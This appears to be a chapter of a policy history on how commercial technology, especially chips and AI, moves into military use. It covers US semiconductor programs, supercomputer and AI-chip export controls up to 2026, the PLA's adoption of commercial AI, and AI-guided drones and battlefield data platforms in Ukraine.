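The program had a modest but more visible effect on the commercial race. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) concludes that VHSIC produced no major advances and that its main success was to turn American chipmakers toward long-term research and specialization. This fits the companies that invested without contracts to avoid falling behind, but it fits Intel, whose chips went on to dominate personal computers, much less well.

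### Strategic Computing

There was hardly any commercial AI market for the military to fall behind. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, began its Strategic Computing program in 1983. According to War on the Rocks, the program spent over $1 billion in ten years on chips, faster processors, new computer designs and AI software. Commercial rivalry helped justify the spending. Along with the Soviet threat, American supporters cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a recently started civilian program to build intelligent computers.

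The subtitle of Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) calls the program a "quest for machine intelligence". DARPA wanted the armed services to support that quest, so its director asked Clinton Kelly, an engineer, to find uses for the research. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kelly helped choose three projects that would suit the technology DARPA expected to have and would also interest the services. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists one for each service: a robotic vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy. Kelly was looking for military uses for computing research, whereas the designers of Minuteman II had started with a missile that needed a smaller computer.

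The Autonomous Land Vehicle was a large eight-wheeled truck that carried cameras, a laser scanner and racks of computers. In 1985 it followed a road at about 3 kilometers an hour, and two years later it could reach about 20 on good stretches of road. It had trouble with shadows and changes in the road surface, and was far from ready for a battlefield. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) nevertheless describes it as the next major advance in outdoor robots. The project's best results probably came through the university groups that worked alongside it. Carnegie Mellon University built a series of self-driving vans with DARPA money, and in 1995 one of its later vehicles steered itself for most of a journey across the United States while people worked the pedals. Commercial self-driving cars arrived much later, after further DARPA competitions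 and far larger private investment.

The Pilot's Associate was a set of cooperating programs that assessed threats, checked the aircraft's condition, proposed tactics and selected what to show the pilot. Two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, demonstrated versions in simulators. No combat squadron received the system, but the Army developed a helicopter version in the 1990s.

Battle management came closest to real use. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, Navy staff tried software that tracked the readiness of ships and suggested replacements when one dropped out. Related DARPA work on planning produced a tool that helped the military schedule the movement of troops and equipment during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis. DARPA officials later said that this tool alone had repaid the agency's entire investment in AI. That claim is hard to check, and it depends on what the planners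 would have managed without the tool.

Some of the technology also reached civilian users. Thinking Machines, which DARPA supported, sold highly parallel computers to oil and financial firms as well as government laboratories, and filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Computers built from cheap commercial processors took over much of that market. DARPA also funded research on speech recognition, and companies that later built commercial systems used methods from that research and hired people who had worked on it.

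Strategic Computing had the money, patience and demanding problems that a rich early customer can offer, but they weren't enough to start an industry. Unlike integrated circuits, which worked in 1962 and needed buyers, the self-driving truck of 1985 had an eager buyer but could not yet do the job. Buying more trucks would have done little to improve the technology.

### From Sematech to commercial standards

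Chipmakers, meanwhile, saw Japan as their rival. Between 1978 and 1985, Japan's share of world integrated circuit production rose from 17.8% to 30.1%, while America's fell from 68.2% to 62.0%. American firms that had wanted no government interference in their early years now asked for help. They won an agreement limiting cheap Japanese chips in 1986 and government support in 1987 for Sematech, a research consortium that settled in Austin, Texas.

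Sematech was meant to improve manufacturing for the whole industry rather than to make chips for weapons. The government was to contribute $100 million a year, through DARPA, and 14 companies $150 million. The argument for using defense money was that weapons depended on chips, and the Pentagon might soon have to buy the best ones abroad. Robert Noyce, the co-inventor of the integrated circuit, became Sematech's chief executive. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, which had refused to join VHSIC, joined Sematech. Members could use the results in commercial products, and outsiders, including foreign firms, could buy the results after two years.

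Industry observers feared that the government would try to direct the Sematech research it was helping to pay for, while government observers feared that the results would not meet military specifications. Commercial goals prevailed, and in 1994 Sematech's board decided to accept no federal money after fiscal year 1996. American chipmakers had recovered by then, but it is hard to know how much Sematech helped, because Korean firms were also taking business from Japanese firms and Intel was selling enormous numbers of processors.

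Perry was by this time Secretary of Defense. In 1982 his task force had wanted a special military program to close the gap with commercial chips. At a VHSIC conference in 1987 he said he was disappointed that the program had only partly brought chipmakers and defense contractors together. In June 1994 he went much further. In a memorandum on specifications and standards, he told the armed services to describe the performance they needed instead of dictating how a supplier should achieve it, and to use commercial standards where they needed more detail. An official who wanted to impose a military specification on a new system would normally need a waiver.

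The case for this policy was already familiar. Slomovic had reported the argument that chips mounted on car engines could withstand the conditions in military specifications, and commercial volume had made such chips cheap and well tested. Opponents argued that a faulty chip is more dangerous in a missile, where it may kill people, than in a bank. Slomovic suggested buying commercial parts and testing them more rigorously. Testing could not solve another old problem, that commercial makers discontinue their products long before the military retires its weapons.

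Perry's memorandum made spin-on the normal way to buy, and the military has since had little prospect of regaining its place in the chip market. *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (Radack, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) puts the Defense Department's share at just under 1% of a $333 billion market. A modern factory moves its silicon wafers in sealed pods of 25, and one pod can yield about 100,000 small chips, more than most weapons programs need. Stopping the line for such a small order is inconvenient for the factory. Companies told the researchers that the department should "look and act like a commercial customer", which is roughly what Perry had ordered 22 years earlier.

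The Defense Department relied on a contract with one American chipmaker, GlobalFoundries, for chips it could trust, but in 2018 the company stopped pursuing the most advanced kind. Blessing recounts that the department turned to Intel in 2024, awarding it $3 billion for secure production of advanced chips.

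## Export limits on computers and AI chips, 1991 to 2026

The Defense Department has little influence over chipmakers as a customer, but the government can still forbid them to sell to rival countries. The United States has restricted commercial exports of supercomputers since the Cold War and of AI chips since 2022, in both cases to hold back foreign militaries.

### Supercomputer ceilings

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, whose members could block one another's sales. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries as well. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes these early controls as fairly simple, because only a few such machines existed and American firms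 made almost all of them.

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and CoCom ended in 1994, but American officials still worried about who was buying supercomputers. Their greatest concern was nuclear weapons. A country that has already tested such weapons can use the results in simulations so that it needs fewer tests, which also helps it hide its progress.

Companies needed a license to export any computer rated above a ceiling, which the rules set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating was a calculation of what a machine could do in principle, so two computers with the same rating could perform quite differently. From January 1996 the ceiling also depended on the destination. Sales to Japan and Western Europe needed no license, while Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Israel belonged to a group of 50 countries where military buyers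 faced a lower ceiling than civilian ones. The table shows the ceilings for China and Russia.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

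The ceiling rose 974-fold in ten years, nearly doubling each year on average. Most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

### Why ordinary machines kept catching up

Businesses and households paid for the development of faster processors by buying faster computers. Because a server contains several processors, each new processor model raised the performance of a whole range of machines. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Officials expected a 6,100-MTOPS processor by the fall, which would bring a four-processor server to about 24,000 MTOPS. They also expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the new ceiling at 28,000.

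GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) traces these forecasts to the computer industry, which planned to make tens of thousands of the products a month. Officials thought they could not control goods sold in such numbers. The 2002 ceiling of 190,000 MTOPS reportedly had a similar origin, since it matched the rating of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. In effect, the government set its limit just above what companies planned to sell next.

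Engineers had also learned to link many cheap computers into a cluster that worked as one machine. By May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee knew of clusters, built from readily available parts, that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the ceiling the government announced 15 months later. A research center in India also had a cluster. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

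Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build them, but that running them was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The controls could still slow a foreign laboratory down and add to its staff's work, even if they could not deny it the computing power.

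Separate ceilings for civilian and military buyers were hard to enforce. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a license to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military. The machine was returned to the United States that November. Russia's nuclear weapons center at Sarov reportedly got 16 IBM computers by evading the license rules. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing center after two years of negotiations. Congress responded in 1997 with a law that gave four departments ten days to object to a proposed sale and required checks on machines after delivery. By January 2002 the backlog of checks had reached about 700, though some of those machines were no longer advanced enough to need controls.

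American computer makers argued that the limits only hurt them, because foreign competitors would sell comparable machines. But the main foreign competitor, Japan's NEC, was under a stricter limit than they were. When the United States raised the ceiling in its agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, the Japanese government protested and would go no higher than 1,500.

### What the auditors criticized

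GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, criticized the government both for keeping controls that did not work and for relaxing them without good reason. The 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that exports of the computers could no longer be controlled. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked the evidence for this conclusion. GAO added in a companion report that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not identified how particular countries might use the computers for defense or what performance levels those uses would require. In early 2000, GAO still complained that nobody had clearly stated which security interests the controls protected.

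GAO reported in December 2000 that clusters made the control system ineffective. It also found that the president's case for the 28,000-MTOPS ceiling covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to that level. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, which civilian buyers in China could now get without a license. In 2002 GAO asked for a more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. According to IT World Canada, GAO found that the 32-processor servers that were supposed to make the increase necessary had "not materialized". Only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed sold such a server.

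These criticisms are compatible, because a control may do little good while officials have no idea what they would lose by relaxing it. But GAO had no replacement to offer. The Commerce Department's advisers had examined three other ways to measure a computer, and none dealt with clusters. In January 2001 President Clinton said he would support ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them.

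The controls did little to slow commercial competition. Processor makers earned their money from office computers and small servers, most of which they could sell without a license, and the forbidden sales were too few to affect their plans.

### What the AI chip rules measure

AI chips looked easier to control. In 2022 Nvidia, an American company, designed most of the chips used to train frontier models and had them made at a handful of advanced factories. A cluster of office computers could not replace them. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS later listed military uses for such chips in the Federal Register, including radar, jamming, signals intelligence and electronic warfare. The list partly addresses GAO's old complaint, but it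 does not give the performance each use requires, and a radar or a jammer needs far less computing than training a frontier model does.

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

A chip can do more operations per second if each one uses shorter, less precise numbers. TPP corrects for this by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can perform about half as many 16-bit operations, which gives the same TPP.

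The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The speed of the links between chips matters because AI chips work in clusters. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China, including the H800, with slower links and nearly the same processing performance. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote in its technical report that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

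BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the condition on links and added a limit on performance density (TPP divided by chip area) to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small chips. BIS also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to its list of restricted companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

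Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H200's TPP, but its memory was faster than that of the H100, then Nvidia's main AI chip. A chip's speed at running a finished model often depends more on how quickly it fetches data from memory than on how quickly it calculates, so the H20 was more useful than one would expect from its TPP.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
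|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | No license needed until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,370 | No license needed until April 2025; government promised licenses in July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licenses from January 2026 |

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule also covered the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

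Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July officials said they would grant licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25%.

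The H20 did not change between April and July, so a new assessment of its military value is unlikely to explain the July decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to negotiations with China over rare earth magnets, in which a limit introduced for military reasons had become something the United States could trade.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new H200 policy into effect on January 15. Officials had presumed they would refuse applications to export these chips to China, but would now review them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the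 number shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer had to screen its own remote users, and an American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. Rules against military use still applied. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds at the same time. Because the testing had to be done in the United States, chips made in Taiwan could not be shipped directly to China.

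The new TPP limit was more than four times the 2022 limit of 4,800. Officials had also raised the limits on supercomputers in the 1990s, but because they thought the machines were impossible to control. This time officials could still control exports of the H200, and chose to allow them on conditions meant to keep China's supply of computing power below America's.

### Rented chips and the rules in late 2026

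A Chinese company can use advanced chips abroad without importing them. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that companies headquartered in China needed licenses for advanced chips wherever they operated, a requirement it said dated from 2023. Quartz (2026) links the guidance to the question of whether Chinese AI companies had been getting the chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

Renting chips was harder to control, because the chips can belong to a data center with no Chinese owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on this in November 2026, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license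 if they know a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. This threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

The total covers linked data centers as well as single ones, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work over several sites. Data centers that already provide this much must get a license within 90 days. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies there. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

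BIS has learned from the old supercomputer rules, which rated each machine separately and missed clusters. The new rule adds up all the chips that a group of customers can use. It still depends on what an exporter knows about a data center's customers, and a customer may hide who owns it. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over BIS's claims that some earlier rental arrangements were already illegal.

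Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia stopped selling China some of the chips the government had allowed. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) quotes the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, as saying that Nvidia would no longer ship licensed chips from its Hopper series, which includes the H200, and that its forecasts included no revenue from them. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company also set up a board committee on national security and export controls.

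### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its chief executive until November 2026, had long argued that the controls were a failure. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. In his view, losing sales in China left American firms with less money for research and sent customers to Chinese rivals such as Huawei. If Chinese developers wrote their software for Huawei's chips, developers in other countries might eventually do the same.

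The learning curve supports part of this argument. Chinese AI companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to order from domestic chipmakers whose products they might otherwise have rejected. Those orders help the chipmakers much as orders for Apollo and Minuteman II helped Fairchild and Texas Instruments. American export limits aimed at China's military could therefore speed up the growth of its commercial chip industry.

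The claim about research money is weaker. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, puts Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China at $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue Nvidia reported. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, so losing the China sales is unlikely to make it cancel its next chip.

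Nvidia could answer that its Chinese sales were so small because of the controls. Before the 2023 revision, China accounted for a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data center revenue. A fifth of the latest quarter's data center revenue would be about $21.5 billion, nine times what Nvidia sold in China. But this assumes Nvidia could have made the extra chips. When factories are full, a chip that does not go to China can go to another customer, so the loss is much smaller.

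Supporters of the controls also reply that China was trying to replace American chips long before 2022, and that Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 when it was available. Selling more chips may therefore not keep Chinese buyers loyal. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment also matter, because a factory with older equipment gets fewer working advanced chips from each wafer, so extra orders do less to lower its costs.

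Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that Nvidia's new export compliance committee could lead to "self-imposed restrictions" and make the company lose its competitive edge (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*).

### Does Chinese commercial AI reach the Chinese military?

American controls apply to commercial companies in China because officials assume that what these companies build will strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China's policy of military-civil fusion gives them reason to think so, since it promotes closer coordination between the defense and civilian sectors so that the PLA can match and eventually surpass the American military. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee had already warned that the distinction between private and state-owned Chinese firms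 was blurred, which made it hard to verify who was using an exported computer.

Purchasing records show that the policy has reached private companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. It identifies 1,560 winners and examines the 338 that won at least two contracts. Close to three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", the study's term for companies that report no state ownership. Defense One (2025) describes them as small firms, mostly founded after 2010, that sell commercial technology with military applications. One company in the study, JOUAV, sells drones and AI software that combines data from thermal sensors. A civilian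 crew could use them to keep watch for the navy from a fishing boat.

Nontraditional vendors made up three-quarters of the firms but won a smaller share of the contracts. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China’s army to rival the US* puts their total at 764. If each notice in the study names one winner, the 1,222 organizations that won only once account for 1,222 contracts, which leaves 1,635 for the other 338. The nontraditional vendors would then have won about 47% of those 1,635, or roughly three each, and state-owned companies and research institutions about ten each. Army Recognition adds that state-owned conglomerates and their institutes still dominate by value.

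The notices leave out secret PLA contracts, which may go mostly to trusted state-owned firms. Companies also report their own ownership, so some of the nontraditional vendors could have undisclosed state investors. The records still establish that the PLA buys AI from many commercial firms. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, sees the range of technologies as a sign of America's "limited ability to really hammer or constrain" China's military modernization, according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

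Besides buying what the market offers, the PLA specifies systems it wants and uses commercial firms' skills to build them. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the PLA's requests for proposals, which cover systems that recognize people by their faces or their walk, recover deleted data, and generate or detect deepfakes. The requests are surprisingly specific for public documents. CSET thinks this is likely because the PLA wants bids from commercial companies outside the traditional defense industry.

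DeepSeek is a purer example of spin-on. It releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the PLA can use them without the company's consent or a contract. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. 100 Trust, a private company cleared for classified projects, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts to install DeepSeek.

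The effect of these systems is harder to know. A tender records what a buyer wants, and a system demonstrated by a university may never be used in a headquarters. Assessing 10,000 scenarios quickly is of little use if the assessments are poor. Still, these examples show Chinese military bodies and their suppliers adopting a commercial model within months of its release.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) can also use foreign models. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but a company cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded. Chip controls do not prevent this either, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The controls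 are more likely to affect the PLA indirectly, by slowing the Chinese companies whose next models it would adopt. Any delay has been modest, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in both cyber skills and general ability.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese companies can make up for some of the computing power they lack by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns from worked solutions that it might otherwise have needed much more computation to discover, and the developer doesn't have to import any chips or model weights.

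On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory that accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. Distillation is not itself illegal, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones.

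Chinese officials had already answered the charge in July talks with the United States, where they defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but this defense does not address whether the companies broke the terms they had accepted.

Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official said the American government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the record better, since DeepSeek and others have published their own training methods, which developers elsewhere have adopted. If the official is right, tighter chip controls would achieve less than American officials hope, because much of Chinese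 firms' progress would be coming from models that American companies sell to the public.

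## Drones and battlefield data in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

American export limits rest on the assumption that commercial technology will end up strengthening armies, and in Ukraine it did so quickly. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, soldiers on both sides flew camera drones made for hobbyists and photographers. By 2026 Ukraine was also giving firms combat footage for training AI and letting them test their products at the front.

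### From hobby parts to guided weapons

At first, adapting commercial drones for the war took little engineering. A consumer quadcopter such as the Mavic, from the Chinese company DJI, already had a stabilized camera and could hover in place, so soldiers used it to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop grenades.

The next weapon was the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which came from drone racing and sends live video to its pilot's goggles. Workshops assembled FPV drones from the frames, motors, batteries, radios and control boards that racers used, and added an explosive charge so that pilots could fly them into vehicles as bombs. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine has made around 4.5 million drones in a single year, most of them small FPV drones, compared with 300,000 in 2023.

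Pilots often lost their radio link to a drone in the last few seconds before it reached the target, because a jammer nearby can drown out their commands and the signal fades as the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Both sides began to fly drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect. According to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, work on countermeasures to the cable had already started, and AI was the next phase.

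Engineers add AI to an FPV drone by attaching a small module, which sometimes consists of a camera and a chip, according to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Such software does several jobs:

- **Terminal guidance.** The pilot selects a target on the screen. The software then finds it again in each new video frame and steers toward it. Because the work happens on board, the drone can finish its attack after the radio link fails.
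- **Target recognition.** A model trained on labeled images marks likely tanks, guns or soldiers for the pilot. Some drones can also search an assigned area and find a target themselves.
- **Navigation under jamming.** When satellite positioning fails, the drone can compare the ground below with stored images to work out where it is.

Much of the software was also a spin-on. Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on footage from the front, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A vision model that can already distinguish cars from trucks needs far fewer examples to learn to recognize a camouflaged howitzer than one trained from scratch.

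Most of these drones still depend on people. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI as improving particular functions without making the whole system autonomous. Interceptors, which hunt other drones, are more autonomous. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom to train AI models*, officials describe interceptors that autonomously destroy Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. One developer has automated 95% of the process. The ministry wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front. Governments have failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty that might limit such weapons.

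### How much AI improves the odds

The best-known estimate comes from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. In a CSIS report covered by Breaking Defense, Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful engagements from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs fewer than one and a half drones per success on average, down from five to ten.

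A higher success rate could justify a much more expensive drone. Suppose an ordinary FPV drone costs $500 and succeeds 15% of the time, while one with AI costs $1,000 and succeeds 75% of the time. Each success would cost about $3,300 with the ordinary drone and $1,300 with the AI drone.

However, Bondar's ranges are wide enough to allow for an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. The gain must also vary with conditions, since terminal guidance helps most where jamming is heavy and adds little where the pilot has a clear signal. If crews save their better drones for the best opportunities, a simple comparison of success rates will overstate the software's effect.

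*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the ministry's software detects 70% of enemy targets in drone video and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The 70% looks similar to the previous figure but measures detection, which is easier than hitting a target. It also leaves out how often the software marks something harmless as a target.

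### Footage and trials for industry

Ukraine's footage is valuable because a company cannot easily film a modern battle. The Ministry of Defence's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million frames in which people have marked the objects a model should learn to recognize. Most come from DELTA, the network Ukrainian forces use to track the battle. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, started with visual and thermal images of aerial targets and runs on software from the American company Palantir, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment for training military AI solutions*.

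The rules for Avengers Labs date from March 2026. According to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a guide by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, a company applies to the ministry, which has 30 days to review the proposal. An approved company signs an agreement that sets where and for how long it may use the platform. The company can train a model there but may not copy the footage.

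Ukraine also offers trials in combat. Brave1, the government's defense technology group, announced a scheme called "Test in Ukraine" in July 2025. A foreign firm sends its product and gives some online training, and Ukrainian forces then try the product out and report back (Free Malaysia Today, *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons*, 2025). Since April 2026 the ministry has also been able to buy small batches of new equipment quickly for use in combat.

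| Scheme | What the firm gets | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs | Training on labeled images of ground and air targets | No copying of data; free for Ukrainian firms; foreign access through government agreements |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Training and testing on images of aerial targets | Ukrainian defense developers, after a security check |
| Test in Ukraine | A combat trial and a report | The firm supplies the product and the training |
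| Fast purchase for combat trials | A first order, a combat report and possibly larger orders | Profit of no more than 25% of production cost |

Ukrainian firms have gained the most so far. More than 130 companies use Brave1 Dataroom and have developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей протидії повітряним цілям*. In November 2026 the ministry announced that Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs would merge.

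Foreign firms are gaining access to Ukraine's battlefield data. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April 2026. In August, Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs, and Denmark has since joined. The British government invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially technology that still works without satellite navigation or reliable communications. Ukraine anonymizes the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

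The German arms maker Diehl completed the first trial under Test in Ukraine, with a ground robot, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. Dozens of companies were running tests in 2026. Because of the 25% cap on profits, firms earn only a modest income from the government's own trial orders, but a favorable report from the front may help them win customers elsewhere, much as Apollo's orders gave Fairchild's circuits credibility.

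### What reaches other markets

So far, most of the drone technology and expertise coming out of Ukraine's war has gone into other countries' weapons. In March 2026 the Ukrainian drone company SkyFall placed first in the opening phase of Drone Dominance, a series of Pentagon competitions for more than $1 billion in contracts. An earlier Pentagon program, Replicator, had aimed to field several thousand drones by 2025 but delivered only hundreds. Chatham House, a London think tank, says Ukrainian specialists have also helped Gulf states and the American military defend against Iranian drones.

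OSW, a Polish research center, reports in *Build with Ukraine* (2026) that joint arms production in the European Union mostly supplies Ukraine, with partner governments paying. It expects this production to expand to other customers. The Kyiv Independent cites a valuation of $6.8 billion for Ukraine's defense technology market and estimates that the country's companies could produce $50 billion worth of weapons. If both figures are roughly right, these companies have reason to want other customers, because they could produce far more than the home market can pay for.

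Civilian products are harder to find. The best candidate is a security system from Sintela, a British startup, which uses British technology and Ukrainian data to turn buried fiber-optic cables into a sensor. It is due to protect a British military site first. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* suggests that airports, prisons, railways and energy plants could use it later. That would be a real spin-off, but in August 2026 the system was still a pilot project, and the government only hoped that civilian use would follow.

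Ukraine's restrictions may slow such transfers, because a company's agreement limits where and for how long it may use the platform. But the restrictions also give Ukraine a reason to keep sharing. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026) that a country which hands over its data loses its bargaining power. If partners have to train models on Ukraine's platform, they need to come back as tactics change and older footage loses its value.

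### The investment boom

Investors have responded to the war and the military budgets that followed it. Bego (2026), a Chatham House paper on how military spending could reshape competition in AI, puts private defense investment in 2025 at more than $48 billion. Venture-backed defense startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October, more than double the total for 2024. Bego cites a PitchBook report from August 2025, before either period had ended, so the figures are best read as estimates.

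The boom in defense investment is large for the arms industry and can transform a drone maker's prospects, but it is small compared with spending on AI. Bego also cites the more than $300 billion that the biggest American technology companies spent on data centers and other infrastructure in 2025. Anthropic alone spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than all those defense startups had raised in ten months.

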